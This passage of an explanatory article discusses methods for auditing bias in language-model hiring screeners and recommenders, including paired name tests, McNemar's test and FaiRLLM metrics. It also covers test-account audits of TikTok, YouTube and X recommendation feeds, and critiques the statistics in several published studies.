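Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces and exceeds the gap from the field experiments. They compare its gap of 2.12 percentage points with an adjusted figure of 1.6 that they attribute to Kline and colleagues, whose headline figure is 2.1. But the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when fewer applicants succeed. White-sounding names brought 50 per cent more callbacks in the 2004 experiment and about 9 per cent more in the 2022 one. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 per cent of all applicants, so it advanced White-coded names only about 2 per cent more often.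 The relative gap is larger for rejections, since the model turned down roughly 10 per cent of Black-coded applicants and 8 per cent of White-coded ones.

The researchers see a reversal between older and newer models, and think that training models to align with human values may have caused it. That is plausible, but their evidence about the older generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in the study that predates 2024. Most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models are also small, cheap versions, which may not behave like the larger ones.

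They also report that models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.1.

In the study, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although the postings and the prompt were the same and the profiles should have been very similar. The researchers don't explain the difference, but something other than the names probably changed between the two runs. Comparisons within each run can still be sound, because both profiles in a pair went through the same set-up.

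### Why only discordant pairs count

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs add equally to the two groups' totals, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one callback rate from the other. The whole gap comes from the discordant pairs, in which one applicant advanced and the other didn't:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

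Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded applicant advanced, c is the number in which only the Black-coded applicant did, and n is the total number of pairs.

If the model favoured neither group, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the 1,396 of them would split into about 698 each way. McNemar's test measures whether the actual split is too uneven for that:

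χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If the coin were fair, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20 and 10.8 only one time in 1,000, so a value of 186 rules out a fair coin.

An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared the two callback rates would get a statistic of roughly 66. That is still decisive, but much weaker than the paired result, because this comparison treats differences between jobs and between résumés as noise. A paired test removes those differences.

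A gap of a given size is also more convincing when it comes from fewer discordant pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B have the same race gap, 1.04 points in favour of Black-coded names, which comes from the same surplus of 249 pairs. But DeepSeek-V3.1 had 2,219 discordant pairs and Qwen3.5-397B had 1,335, so their test statistics are 28 and 46 respectively.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but here each job posting contributes four pairs. If a model responds unusually to one posting, it could produce four similar results that the test would count as separate evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore also drew whole postings at random 2,000 times, recalculated the gap each time, and reached the same conclusions.

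With so many pairs, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. Gemini-2.5-flash's surplus of 90 pairs gives a statistic of 4.1, just over the usual significance threshold. An auditor who tests 14 models should expect an occasional result like that by chance. Neither the Gemini-2.5-flash race gap nor the Grok-4.1-fast one remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Decisions that change in both directions

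GPT-5.4-mini has almost no race gap on average, but changing the applicant's name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs (7.4 per cent). It was more sensitive to names than GPT-3.5-turbo, whose decision changed in 5.8 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's average gap is small because the changes nearly cancelled out, with 871 favouring the White-coded applicant and 904 favouring the Black-coded one.

This has at least three possible explanations. The model may favour White-coded names for some jobs and Black-coded names for others, much as the companies in the 2022 experiment differed on gender. It may respond to particular names for reasons unrelated to race. Or some of the changes may be random variation between runs, since models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

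Two easy controls would help separate these explanations. The auditor could submit the same application twice, and then swap one White-coded name for another. If Emily and Anne get different answers about as often as Emily and Lakisha do, most of the changes aren't due to race. Counting b and c separately for each type of job would show whether opposite biases are cancelling out.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar one step earlier in the hiring process. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. Nghiem and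 colleagues warn that ordinary fairness audits might miss this instability. An audit that reported only the gap would miss it, but the total number of discordant pairs would reveal it, so audits should report b and c, not just their difference.

Some audits find no gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. For hiring, average name effects in recent models appear to be small, to vary from model to model, and to favour Black-coded names more often than White-coded ones.

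### Writing the test résumés automatically

Researchers used to write matched résumés by hand, which is too slow for a company that retrains its matching software every few weeks. Yashwant and colleagues, six of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup and one at a university, propose that language models do the writing:

1. One model writes a set of base résumés that contain qualifications but no clues to identity. Some match the job and some don't.
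2. Another step makes variants of each résumé, adding a signal of a single trait: sex, age, place of residence, language or disability.
3. The system under test ranks every version against the job description. In their demonstration this is a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align.
4. Software compares each variant with its base résumé on nine measures and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

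Including unqualified applicants is a good idea because an audit that uses only strong résumés can detect whether a trait lowers a qualified person's ranking, but not whether it raises an unqualified person's.

The main danger is that a model asked to add a sign of age or disability will also change how capable the applicant sounds. Yashwant and colleagues guard against this by separating the two writing steps and instructing the second to preserve qualifications. Because the model may not follow that instruction, the auditor could also compare the two texts line by line and discard any pair that differs in more than the intended signal. Where a language model also does the ranking, Yashwant and colleagues recommend using a different family of models to write the résumés, in case a model ranks text in its own style higher.

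They tried the method on five jobs and 100 base applicants, with ten versions of each applicant, one neutral and nine with an added signal. Changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance for every trait. Two other measures, the average change in rank and the quality of the ranking, gave borderline warnings.

One of those warnings concerned the neutral version, which has no demographic signal, so it can't reflect bias caused by an added trait. Probably either the ranking was already mediocre or the threshold was too strict. This is a reason to run every measure on unchanged résumés before interpreting the results for the changed ones.

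### When the résumé has no name

A paired test on names measures only what the name does. Many employers hide names from their software, and groups can still fare differently.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. For *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, they took about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, removed names, locations and contact details, and asked nine general-purpose models to score each candidate. They counted a score in the upper half as a selection. GPT-4o selected Asian candidates at the highest rate, 76.6 per cent, and Native American candidates at the lowest, 59.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio of lowest to highest rate ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the nine models and was 0.96 for Eightfold's own product.

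These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues. The real résumés differed in content as well as in the candidates' race, so the gaps could reflect proxies, differences in experience, or both. Eightfold also has an obvious interest in the comparison. Still, because there were no names to swap, a paired test on names would not have found these gaps.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) used invented Australian résumés with the identifying details removed, and found that models could still work out the applicant's ethnic and cultural background from what remained. The study notes that this doesn't show that the models use the information when they decide.

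### Adding a trait to a request for recommendations

A paired test can also change a trait of the person who receives the list. The best-known test of this kind is FaiRLLM, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* In the neutral prompt, a fan of a particular singer or film director asks for 20 song or film titles. The researchers then add one trait, so the same request comes from, say, a female fan or an African fan. They used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight kinds of trait, and compared each list with the neutral one.

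The comparison produces two numbers. For each value a of a trait, Sim(a) is the average similarity between the neutral lists and the lists with that value added. Then:

SNSR = largest Sim(a) − smallest Sim(a)

SNSV = √[ average over a of (Sim(a) − average of all Sim values)² ]

SNSR and SNSV stand for sensitive-to-neutral similarity range and variance, although SNSV as defined here is a standard deviation. Higher values mean that the trait changes some groups' lists more than others'.

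The measures compare each group's list with the neutral list because many people don't state their race or religion when they ask for a film. If the neutral list closely resembles the list for American fans but not the one for African fans, the model may be treating users as American by default. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the group whose list is least similar to the neutral one "disadvantaged".

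The table gives their results for ChatGPT in 2023, using Jaccard similarity.

| Trait | Films: highest similarity | Films: lowest similarity | Films: SNSR | Music: SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.193 | 0.048 |
| Race | 0.491 | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| Continent | 0.573 | 0.434 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| Gender | 0.545 | 0.459 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.406 | 0.341 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
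| Occupation | 0.512 | 0.459 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Age | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Physical traits | 0.540 | 0.533 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

For race, the recommendations for the least affected group included about 13 of the 20 neutral films, and those for the most affected group included about 10. Among continents, "African" was the disadvantaged value, and misspelling it as "Afrian" or "Africcan" made little difference. The disparity between continents remained when the researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese.

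Even the most harmless-looking traits changed about six of the 20 recommended films. Any extra word in the prompt might have the same effect, and FaiRLLM has no control with an irrelevant label, such as "a left-handed fan", to rule this out. The physical traits come closest to such a control. The lowest similarities for race and religion are well below those for physical traits, so the traits themselves probably account for some of the change.

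Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with SERP*, a measure that gives shared items more weight if they rank high. Those figures look about four times too small. Music lists with a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 share 17 or 18 of their 20 songs, so the published formula should give them a score of at least about 0.7, but the table gives about 0.25. The order of the groups isn't affected, but these SERP* values aren't safe to compare with those from other studies.

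### What the range leaves out

SNSR measures how unevenly a trait changes the lists, so it can be zero even when the changes are large. If adding any gender replaced every film on everybody's list, all the similarities would be zero, and so would the SNSR.

In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) trained a Llama model on the MovieLens-1M ratings to recommend ten films from a user's history, then added the user's gender or age group to the prompt. The average similarity to the neutral list was 0.83 for gender and 0.82 for age, so age changed the lists slightly more. But the SNSR was 0.052 for gender and 0.002 for age. A reader who saw only the SNSR would conclude that age had almost no effect on the recommendations.

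Goksu and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the request. In a closely related version of their model, the similarity between the lists was then 0.75, so rewording seems to have changed the lists more than adding a gender did. The comparison is only approximate because the two versions of the model used different formats for film titles, but few studies in this area include such a baseline.

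The researchers then tried to reduce the disparities by balancing the training data. With equal numbers of examples from men and women, the difference between the two groups in how often the model found a hidden favourite film rose from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. When the data was balanced by age, the difference between older and younger users fell from 0.69 to 0.38 points. Neither change means much, because each version of the model was trained only once and the test had one hidden film for each of 4,995 users, which gives these differences a margin of error of about two points either way.

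In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the studies that followed FaiRLLM and found that many report a single run, even though these systems can give a different list each time.

Some later studies also change more than one thing at once. *FairEval* (2025) applied measures of this kind to ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and added personality to the demographic traits. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) also included personality in its comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Its neutral prompt asks for popular films suitable for a general audience, while its example of a personality prompt comes from an introverted film lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories. A good recommender should give these two people different films because they asked for different things.

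The published scores don't clearly support Sah's conclusion that personality prompts significantly improve the match between recommendations and personality. For ChatGPT, both measures of the match fell with films and with music. For DeepSeek with films, one measure rose from 0.28 to 0.85 while the other fell from 0.71 to 0.34. Sah used only five user profiles for films and five for music, so all of these results are weak evidence. Sah's SNSV is a true variance, which makes it the square of the FaiRLLM figure for the same similarities. A FaiRLLM value of 0.06 would be about 0.004 in Sah's paper.

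### Unfair treatment or wanted personalisation

A hiring decision should not depend on the race that a name suggests, but when a personal attribute changes a list of recommended films, it is less obvious that the new list is worse. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) make this their main criticism of FaiRLLM in *CFaiRLLM*, saying that it treats any difference between lists as unfair without checking what the user likes. That slightly overstates the case, since SNSR responds only when lists differ more for some groups than for others. But the objection still applies, because one group's tastes may really be further from the default.

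As an alternative to similarity scores, Deldjoo and Di Noia hide some of each user's later ratings and check which recommendations the user liked. In their example, the user enjoys comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt says that the user is female, most of the films change, but the new list contains as many of the user's hidden favourites as the neutral list, so they call the result fair. When the prompt says that the user is a teenage girl, the list stays close to the neutral one but contains none of the hidden favourites, while the neutral list contains two. They call this result unfair, although it would have passed a test based on similarity.

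The argument is convincing, but their published measure doesn't quite match it. They keep only the hidden favourites in each list and calculate the Jaccard similarity between the two sets. Suppose the neutral list contains two of a woman's favourites and the other list contains two different favourites. Both lists serve her equally well, yet their similarity is zero. Counting the favourites in each list would fit the argument better.

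In tests of ChatGPT with 150 users for films and about as many for music, combining traits such as age and gender widened the gaps, especially for music. This is a reason to test combinations, since a system could treat women and teenagers reasonably well on average and still serve teenage girls badly.

More recent work tends to accept that similar lists need not benefit users equally. Wu and He (2026) say so explicitly in *FAIDER*, and so report ranking quality as well as stability. They define stability as a limit on how much a list's meaning may shift when only a protected attribute changes. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this definition counts replacing a film with a similar one as a small change. Their method penalises recommendations that differ too much from those for similar users in other groups. A flexible penalty generally balanced stability and quality better than a strict limit.

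Someone who calls a changed list unfair first needs to show that the trait changes it more than an irrelevant label or a reworded request does. They then need to show that the change, or the default list, leaves one group worse off. That could mean recommending fewer films that the person enjoys, or jobs that are less senior or pay less. Harm is easier to establish for jobs because almost everyone prefers higher pay.

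Anyone who defends the change as personalisation must also show that the trait adds information about the user's taste beyond the viewing history. To test this, the auditor gives the system each user's history three times, with no label, the true label and a false label, and counts how many of the user's hidden favourites appear in each list of recommendations. If "female" is useful information, adding it should improve the recommendations for women and worsen them for men. If it worsens them for both, the system is applying a stereotype.

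Using a personal attribute to make recommendations is easiest to defend when the user is new and the system knows nothing else about them, and hardest to defend when the attribute overrides what the user has watched. Deldjoo and Di Noia imagine an action fan who gets *Mad Max: Fury Road* and *John Wick* from a neutral request, but *Under the Tuscan Sun* and *Eat Pray Love* after mentioning that she is a middle-aged woman.

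Hidden favourites are an imperfect test of recommendations, because people can only rate what they have come across, and earlier recommendations influenced what they came across. If a service has shown women mostly romances for years, their ratings will make romances look like the right recommendation. Accuracy is also not enough when recommending jobs, because a system might correctly predict that women click on fewer engineering jobs and still do harm by hiding those jobs from a woman who is looking for one.

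## Changing a user's behaviour with test accounts

Recommendations on TikTok and YouTube depend on what a user has watched, so auditors have to change an account's behaviour, not just a word in a prompt, and they do this with test accounts. Audits of the same platform have reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they compared their test accounts with different baselines.

### How an audit of a live platform runs

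Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited the app's "For You" feed from April to November 2024. Each weekly round had five steps:

1. Create matched accounts. The researchers opened 21 new accounts on 21 phones of the same model, with common American names and ages from 22 to 24.
2. Give them different histories. For one day, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and nine watched up to 400 from Republican channels. The other three skipped this step and served as a neutral baseline.
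3. Collect recommendations. For six days, each account watched whatever the feed served, up to 1,200 videos.
4. Label the videos. Three language models read each available English transcript and voted on whether the video was political and which party it supported or attacked.
5. Compare. The researchers paired a Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, then cut the longer list to the length of the shorter. They dropped pairs that had watched fewer than 150 videos each.

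The accounts watched ten videos at a time and then paused for an hour to get past TikTok's bot detection, according to an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). This didn't always work, and only 323 of 567 attempts met the researchers' standards. TikTok's stricter detection ended the study on 11 November. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the project, adds that the Texas phones lost their connection for part of the summer while nobody was available to fix them.

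An audit with test accounts needs a control for location, as well as identical twin accounts to measure how much results vary between repeated runs. TikTok uses a phone's GPS and internet address, so Ibrahim and colleagues faked both before installing the app. They ran their own servers because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of commercial ones. They also reset every phone to its factory settings between rounds, so that nothing carried over from the previous account.

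Accounts being compared also have to run at the same time, because an event such as a televised debate can fill everybody's feed with politics. The order of actions matters too if a platform gives more weight to recent views. Two accounts that watch the same 60 videos in opposite orders may then get different recommendations.

Auditors can also check whether an account's history had any effect. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts on partisan channels and confirmed from their feeds that TikTok was treating them as partisan before comparing the order of comments under test videos. Without this check, an identical order could mean either that TikTok doesn't personalise comment order or that the training failed.

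### Replaying real people's histories

Few people watch 400 party videos in a day, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their test accounts histories taken from actual viewers. The research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and 4,583 of them had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers drew 24,871 histories of 120 videos each from these records. They scored every channel's partisanship on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, where anything above 0.16 counts as far right.

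The researchers selected 125 histories for the main experiment, 32 of them almost entirely centrist and 93 with low, medium or high amounts of far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up only 1.12 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. They classified people by their first 60 videos only, because selecting them by their later viewing could have predetermined the result.

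For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos in the same order. One of them, the control, then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule: play the top video in the sidebar, a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar, or a random one of the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers planned three repeats for each person and ended up with 1,304 runs. At each step they calculated:

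preference = partisan score of the control's video − partisan score of the rule-following account's video

A positive number means the person's own viewing was further right than the videos YouTube recommended. The table gives the results of a regression on these differences.

| Rule | Basic gap (95% interval) | Added for each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the sidebar | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.003 |
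| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.003 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.002 |

The last column shows that thirty far-right videos in the first half add 0.06 to 0.09 to the gap, or about one standard deviation. The basic gap is harder to interpret because it is the gap for someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, which describes few people in the sample, if any. The regression explains only 3 to 7 per cent of the variation, so individual runs differed widely.

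Direct comparisons of the videos agree with the regression. The four accounts watched similar videos for centrists, but all three rules led to much more moderate videos for the heaviest far-right viewers. Two extra experiments gave similar results, one with far-left viewers and one in which the accounts subscribed to the person's three favourite channels.

The researchers also looked at people who had just watched two to four far-right videos in a short burst. These people tend to watch more partisan videos afterwards. Rule-following accounts that had watched the same burst drifted further from the person's later viewing than usual, towards the centre. The burst therefore seems to reflect a change in what the person wants, rather than triggering an overreaction by YouTube.

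Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences, and that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". The design doesn't fully support the first claim. The control account replays what people watched while YouTube was recommending videos to them, so some of those choices were already responses to recommendations. The experiment shows that if people had followed recommendations blindly, the videos they watched would have been more moderate, but it can't show what they would have watched on a YouTube with no recommendations.

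### How quickly a partisan history fades

A second experiment tested what happens when a user's interests change. Each account copied the viewing history of one of 44 far-right users for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. The study included 233 runs and 45,435 watched videos.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. This took about as long whether the account had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before the switch. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. The effect of the earlier viewing on the homepage took longer to fade for accounts with a longer far-right history.

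An auditor who checked only the sidebar would conclude that a user can easily leave far-right content behind, but the homepage might still recommend it. The result also assumes that the user watches only centrist videos after the switch. Someone who clicks on one of the remaining far-right recommendations might take much longer to get rid of them.

For the test accounts, the researchers reused more than 150 Google accounts and cleared the watch history before each run. They halved people's viewing times and pauses, which compressed months of use into two or three days. They acknowledge that a slower experiment might give different results. Their data also leaves out phones, and their channel scores ignore differences between videos from the same channel.

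### A hundred thousand accounts on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used far more accounts with much simpler histories. Each of 100,000 accounts watched 100 random videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and used the account to follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

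They scored individual videos by who shared them on Twitter. If the people who tweeted a video followed L well-known accounts on the left and R on the right, its slant was:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

The first homepage recommendation matched the account's own category 58 per cent of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5 per cent for very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the match rates were 34 and 48 per cent. The average slant of the matching videos changed little as the accounts followed "up next" recommendations, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones.

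Haroon and colleagues also report that very-right accounts received 37 per cent more very-right videos by the end of the trail than at the start. They describe this as an increase deeper in the trail, but their figures show a 70 per cent jump at the first step and a smaller excess at the twentieth. This looks more like an immediate response to the account's history than a gradual increase.

The most worrying result concerns recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Their share rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts encountered at least one. Such small shares can affect this many accounts because a 2 per cent chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance overall. Very-right accounts received 22,146 of these recommendations, but centrist accounts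 received 16,101, so most of this exposure didn't depend on a right-wing history. The listed channels range from QAnon and white identitarian ones to ones labelled "Socialist".

### TikTok during the 2024 election

Ibrahim and colleagues found that Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more videos on their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos from the opposing side. (These seem to be percentage points, since the paper defines skew as a difference between rates.)

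Most of the difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent.

The paper's formula for weekly skew needs correcting. It subtracts the Democratic accounts' average score from the Republican accounts' average, where scores run from −1 (all Democratic) to +1 (all Republican). An even-handed feed that gave Republican accounts +0.8 and Democratic accounts −0.8 would have a skew of 1.6. The researchers report that the skew stayed stable while the groups moved apart, so they probably added the two averages, which gives zero in this example.

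Republican videos might simply have been more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models that picked videos in proportion to likes, comments, followers and similar measures, and none reproduced a skew as large as the real one. The 2025 version adds that, to explain the skew, any hidden measure of popularity would need a gap between the parties 98 times as large as the gap in likes. That figure is weaker evidence if the gap in likes was very small. The models also seem to draw on videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, in which case they can't show how much Republican material was available on the whole platform.

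A more serious problem is that the histories differed in type of channel as well as in party. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels on followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may recommend different videos to people who watch politicians than to people who watch independent creators, whatever the party. The researchers acknowledge this. A follow-up could separate the two explanations by training some accounts on Republican politicians and others on independent Democratic creators.

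They also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in videos favouring their own party. This is weak support, because the questions covered changes between March 2024 and the survey a year later, when Donald Trump was back in office and probably more prominent in everyone's feed.

### Why the conclusions differ

The three audits differ in what they did and, above all, in what they treated as the normal result.

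| | Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | YouTube | YouTube | TikTok |
| Scale | 1,304 runs in the main experiment | 100,000 accounts | 323 runs |
| History | 60 videos a real person watched | 100 videos of one political category | Up to 400 videos from one party's channels |
| Next step | Copy the person or follow a rule | Follow "up next" | Watch the feed |
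| Compared with | What the person watched next | The start of the trail, and other accounts | Accounts trained on the other party |
| Conclusion | Recommendations moderate viewing | Recommendations match the user's politics, with some problematic channels | The feed favours Republican content |

The two YouTube audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Haroon and colleagues' data, the first homepage recommendation was very right 65.5 per cent of the time for an account whose history contained only very-right videos, and 24.1 per cent of the time for a centrist account. YouTube therefore gave the very-right account far more very-right videos than it gave the centrist account, but fewer than the very-right account's own history contained. The first comparison measures personalisation and the second measures whether YouTube intensifies what people already watch, so both conclusions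 can be true.

Neither audit found a strong drift to the extremes, which offers some reassurance that YouTube doesn't turn moderate viewers into extremists. Haroon and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for the concern that YouTube keeps recommending extreme videos to people who already watch them.

Studies disagree more sharply about which party YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues see signs of a right-wing bias, partly because even centrist accounts received more right-leaning videos than centrist or left-leaning ones. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, using six types of account, from far left to far right. Differences in training videos, labelling methods and dates could each contribute to the disagreement. Settling it would take a joint audit that ran both teams' accounts at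 the same time and scored the same recommendations with both labelling methods.

TikTok users have much less choice over the next video. A test like Hosseinmardi and colleagues' would reveal less there, because most of what a person has watched came from the feed.

### Newer audits

On X, auditors can compare two feeds for the same account. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 accounts during the 2024 US election and compared the algorithmic "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. Political posts were 14.2 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, which would raise their share from 38 to about 43 per cent. The algorithm showed left-leaning accounts over 22 per cent more right-leaning content and right-leaning accounts 17 per cent less left-leaning content.

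Because each account serves as its own control, differences between accounts can't explain the result. But a chronological feed favours people who post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If right-leaning accounts posted less often but attracted more replies, a ranking based on engagement would raise their share of the feed even if it used no information about anyone's politics.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts during the 2022 midterms to study how much of a user's exposure to partisan content and rumours comes from the accounts they follow and how much comes from the recommender.

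*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by language models. On several topics, the feed soon moved towards popular, safe material, but on US politics it gradually drifted towards the side the account opposed. Earlier audits had found a push to the right, and the researchers suggest that events in the US may explain the difference. TikTok could also have changed its system, and outside auditors can't easily distinguish these explanations.

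Other recent audits test whether users can get rid of content they don't want, which is a practical form of reachability. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used test accounts to build up an interest in a topic, then tried different ways of removing it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) examined the "Not Interested" button in TikTok's mobile app, whereas earlier audits had mostly used the website. It notes that a detectable effect from pressing the button may still be much smaller than users expect.

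Researchers can also use test accounts to answer users' questions. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, Kyrgyz users asked whether YouTube was steering their children towards non-Indigenous content. They also suggested ways to steer YouTube back, and the researchers tested these.

The evidence on Instagram that Ibrahim and colleagues discuss comes from experiments on real people rather than test accounts. In one, people deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, with no measurable effect on polarisation. That result is about attitudes and doesn't show whether Instagram recommends more content from one party, which a test account would measure.

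### Whether scripted accounts behave like people

A common objection is that no real person behaves like a test account. Real people skip videos, search for things and close the app, whereas Haroon and colleagues' accounts followed every "up next" recommendation. The researchers say their results show what would happen if users also followed every recommendation.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, measured how much such choices matter. They simulated Twitter using data donated by 739 volunteers through a browser add-on, which recorded the posts each person saw and whether they liked or reposted them. They trained a model on these records to predict how likely a user was to engage with any post, then simulated two feeds for 6,363 French accounts over 15 days, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other by time.

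The effect of ranking on the age of posts depended heavily on how many accounts a user followed. For users who followed 10 to 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. For users who followed a realistic number of accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, so the difference was nearly twice as large. One earlier audit of Twitter had used accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

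Short sessions had the opposite effect. The median age of posts differed between the two feeds by about 4.1 hours when the account read ten posts and by 3.4 hours when it read 50. The two errors partly cancel out in an audit with few followed accounts and short sessions, but auditors should not rely on this.

The simulation also shows how averages can mislead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that ranking by engagement favours posts close to each user's own views, but its average effect looks like a bias towards the right. Across all users, it increased the visibility of far-right members of the French parliament by 70 per cent. Far-left users, however, saw 42 per cent more posts from communist members and 31 per cent fewer from the centrist governing party.

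But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that far-left users also saw up to twice as many posts from some far-right politicians. They explain this with a second political dimension, hostility to elites, which the two groups share. The model produced these differences without any instruction to favour a party. This is a reason for caution about Twitter's own 2021 experiment, which reported averages for whole countries. The simulation can't show what Twitter's real algorithm did, because it used a much simpler model and left out how each day's clicks affect the next day's feed.

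How much realism an audit needs depends on its claim. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that an advantage of automated accounts is that they exclude real users' activity, so they can show an algorithm's baseline behaviour. If an account that watches nothing political receives mostly right-wing videos, that is informative even though nobody uses the app that way. A claim about how many people encounter extremist videos needs more realism, because the number depends on what people click.

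Auditors can make their evidence more realistic by replaying histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did. This gives an account a believable past, but its next actions still follow a rule. A language model can make those actions more lifelike by choosing what to watch, as in the audit with 68 TikTok accounts. But if the same model also labels the videos, it will make the same mistakes in both tasks. For example, if it took a satirical video for sincere support, it would choose that video for the account to watch and then label it as a successful match.

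The third way is to collect data from real users. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) used volunteers because earlier audits of Twitter had each used only eight test accounts, whose behaviour was improvised. Users also notice problems that auditors wouldn't think to look for. AlgorithmWatch describes a small test that spread widely on Twitter and led the company to switch off an algorithm that favoured certain skin tones.

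However, donated data makes it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own preferences, which is the problem test accounts were meant to solve. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5 per cent more likely than women to see videos about Trump, according to data from a university research project. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project, said one of the "big questions" was how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people want. Volunteers may also differ from other users, especially if the add-on records everything they see.

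Real data and test accounts therefore work best together. Donated records can show how long people scroll, how many accounts they follow and how often they accept a recommendation. Test accounts can then vary one of these at a time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have published the session lengths they recorded, which had a median of 30 posts, so auditors no longer have to guess them.

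## Errors that come from the audit itself

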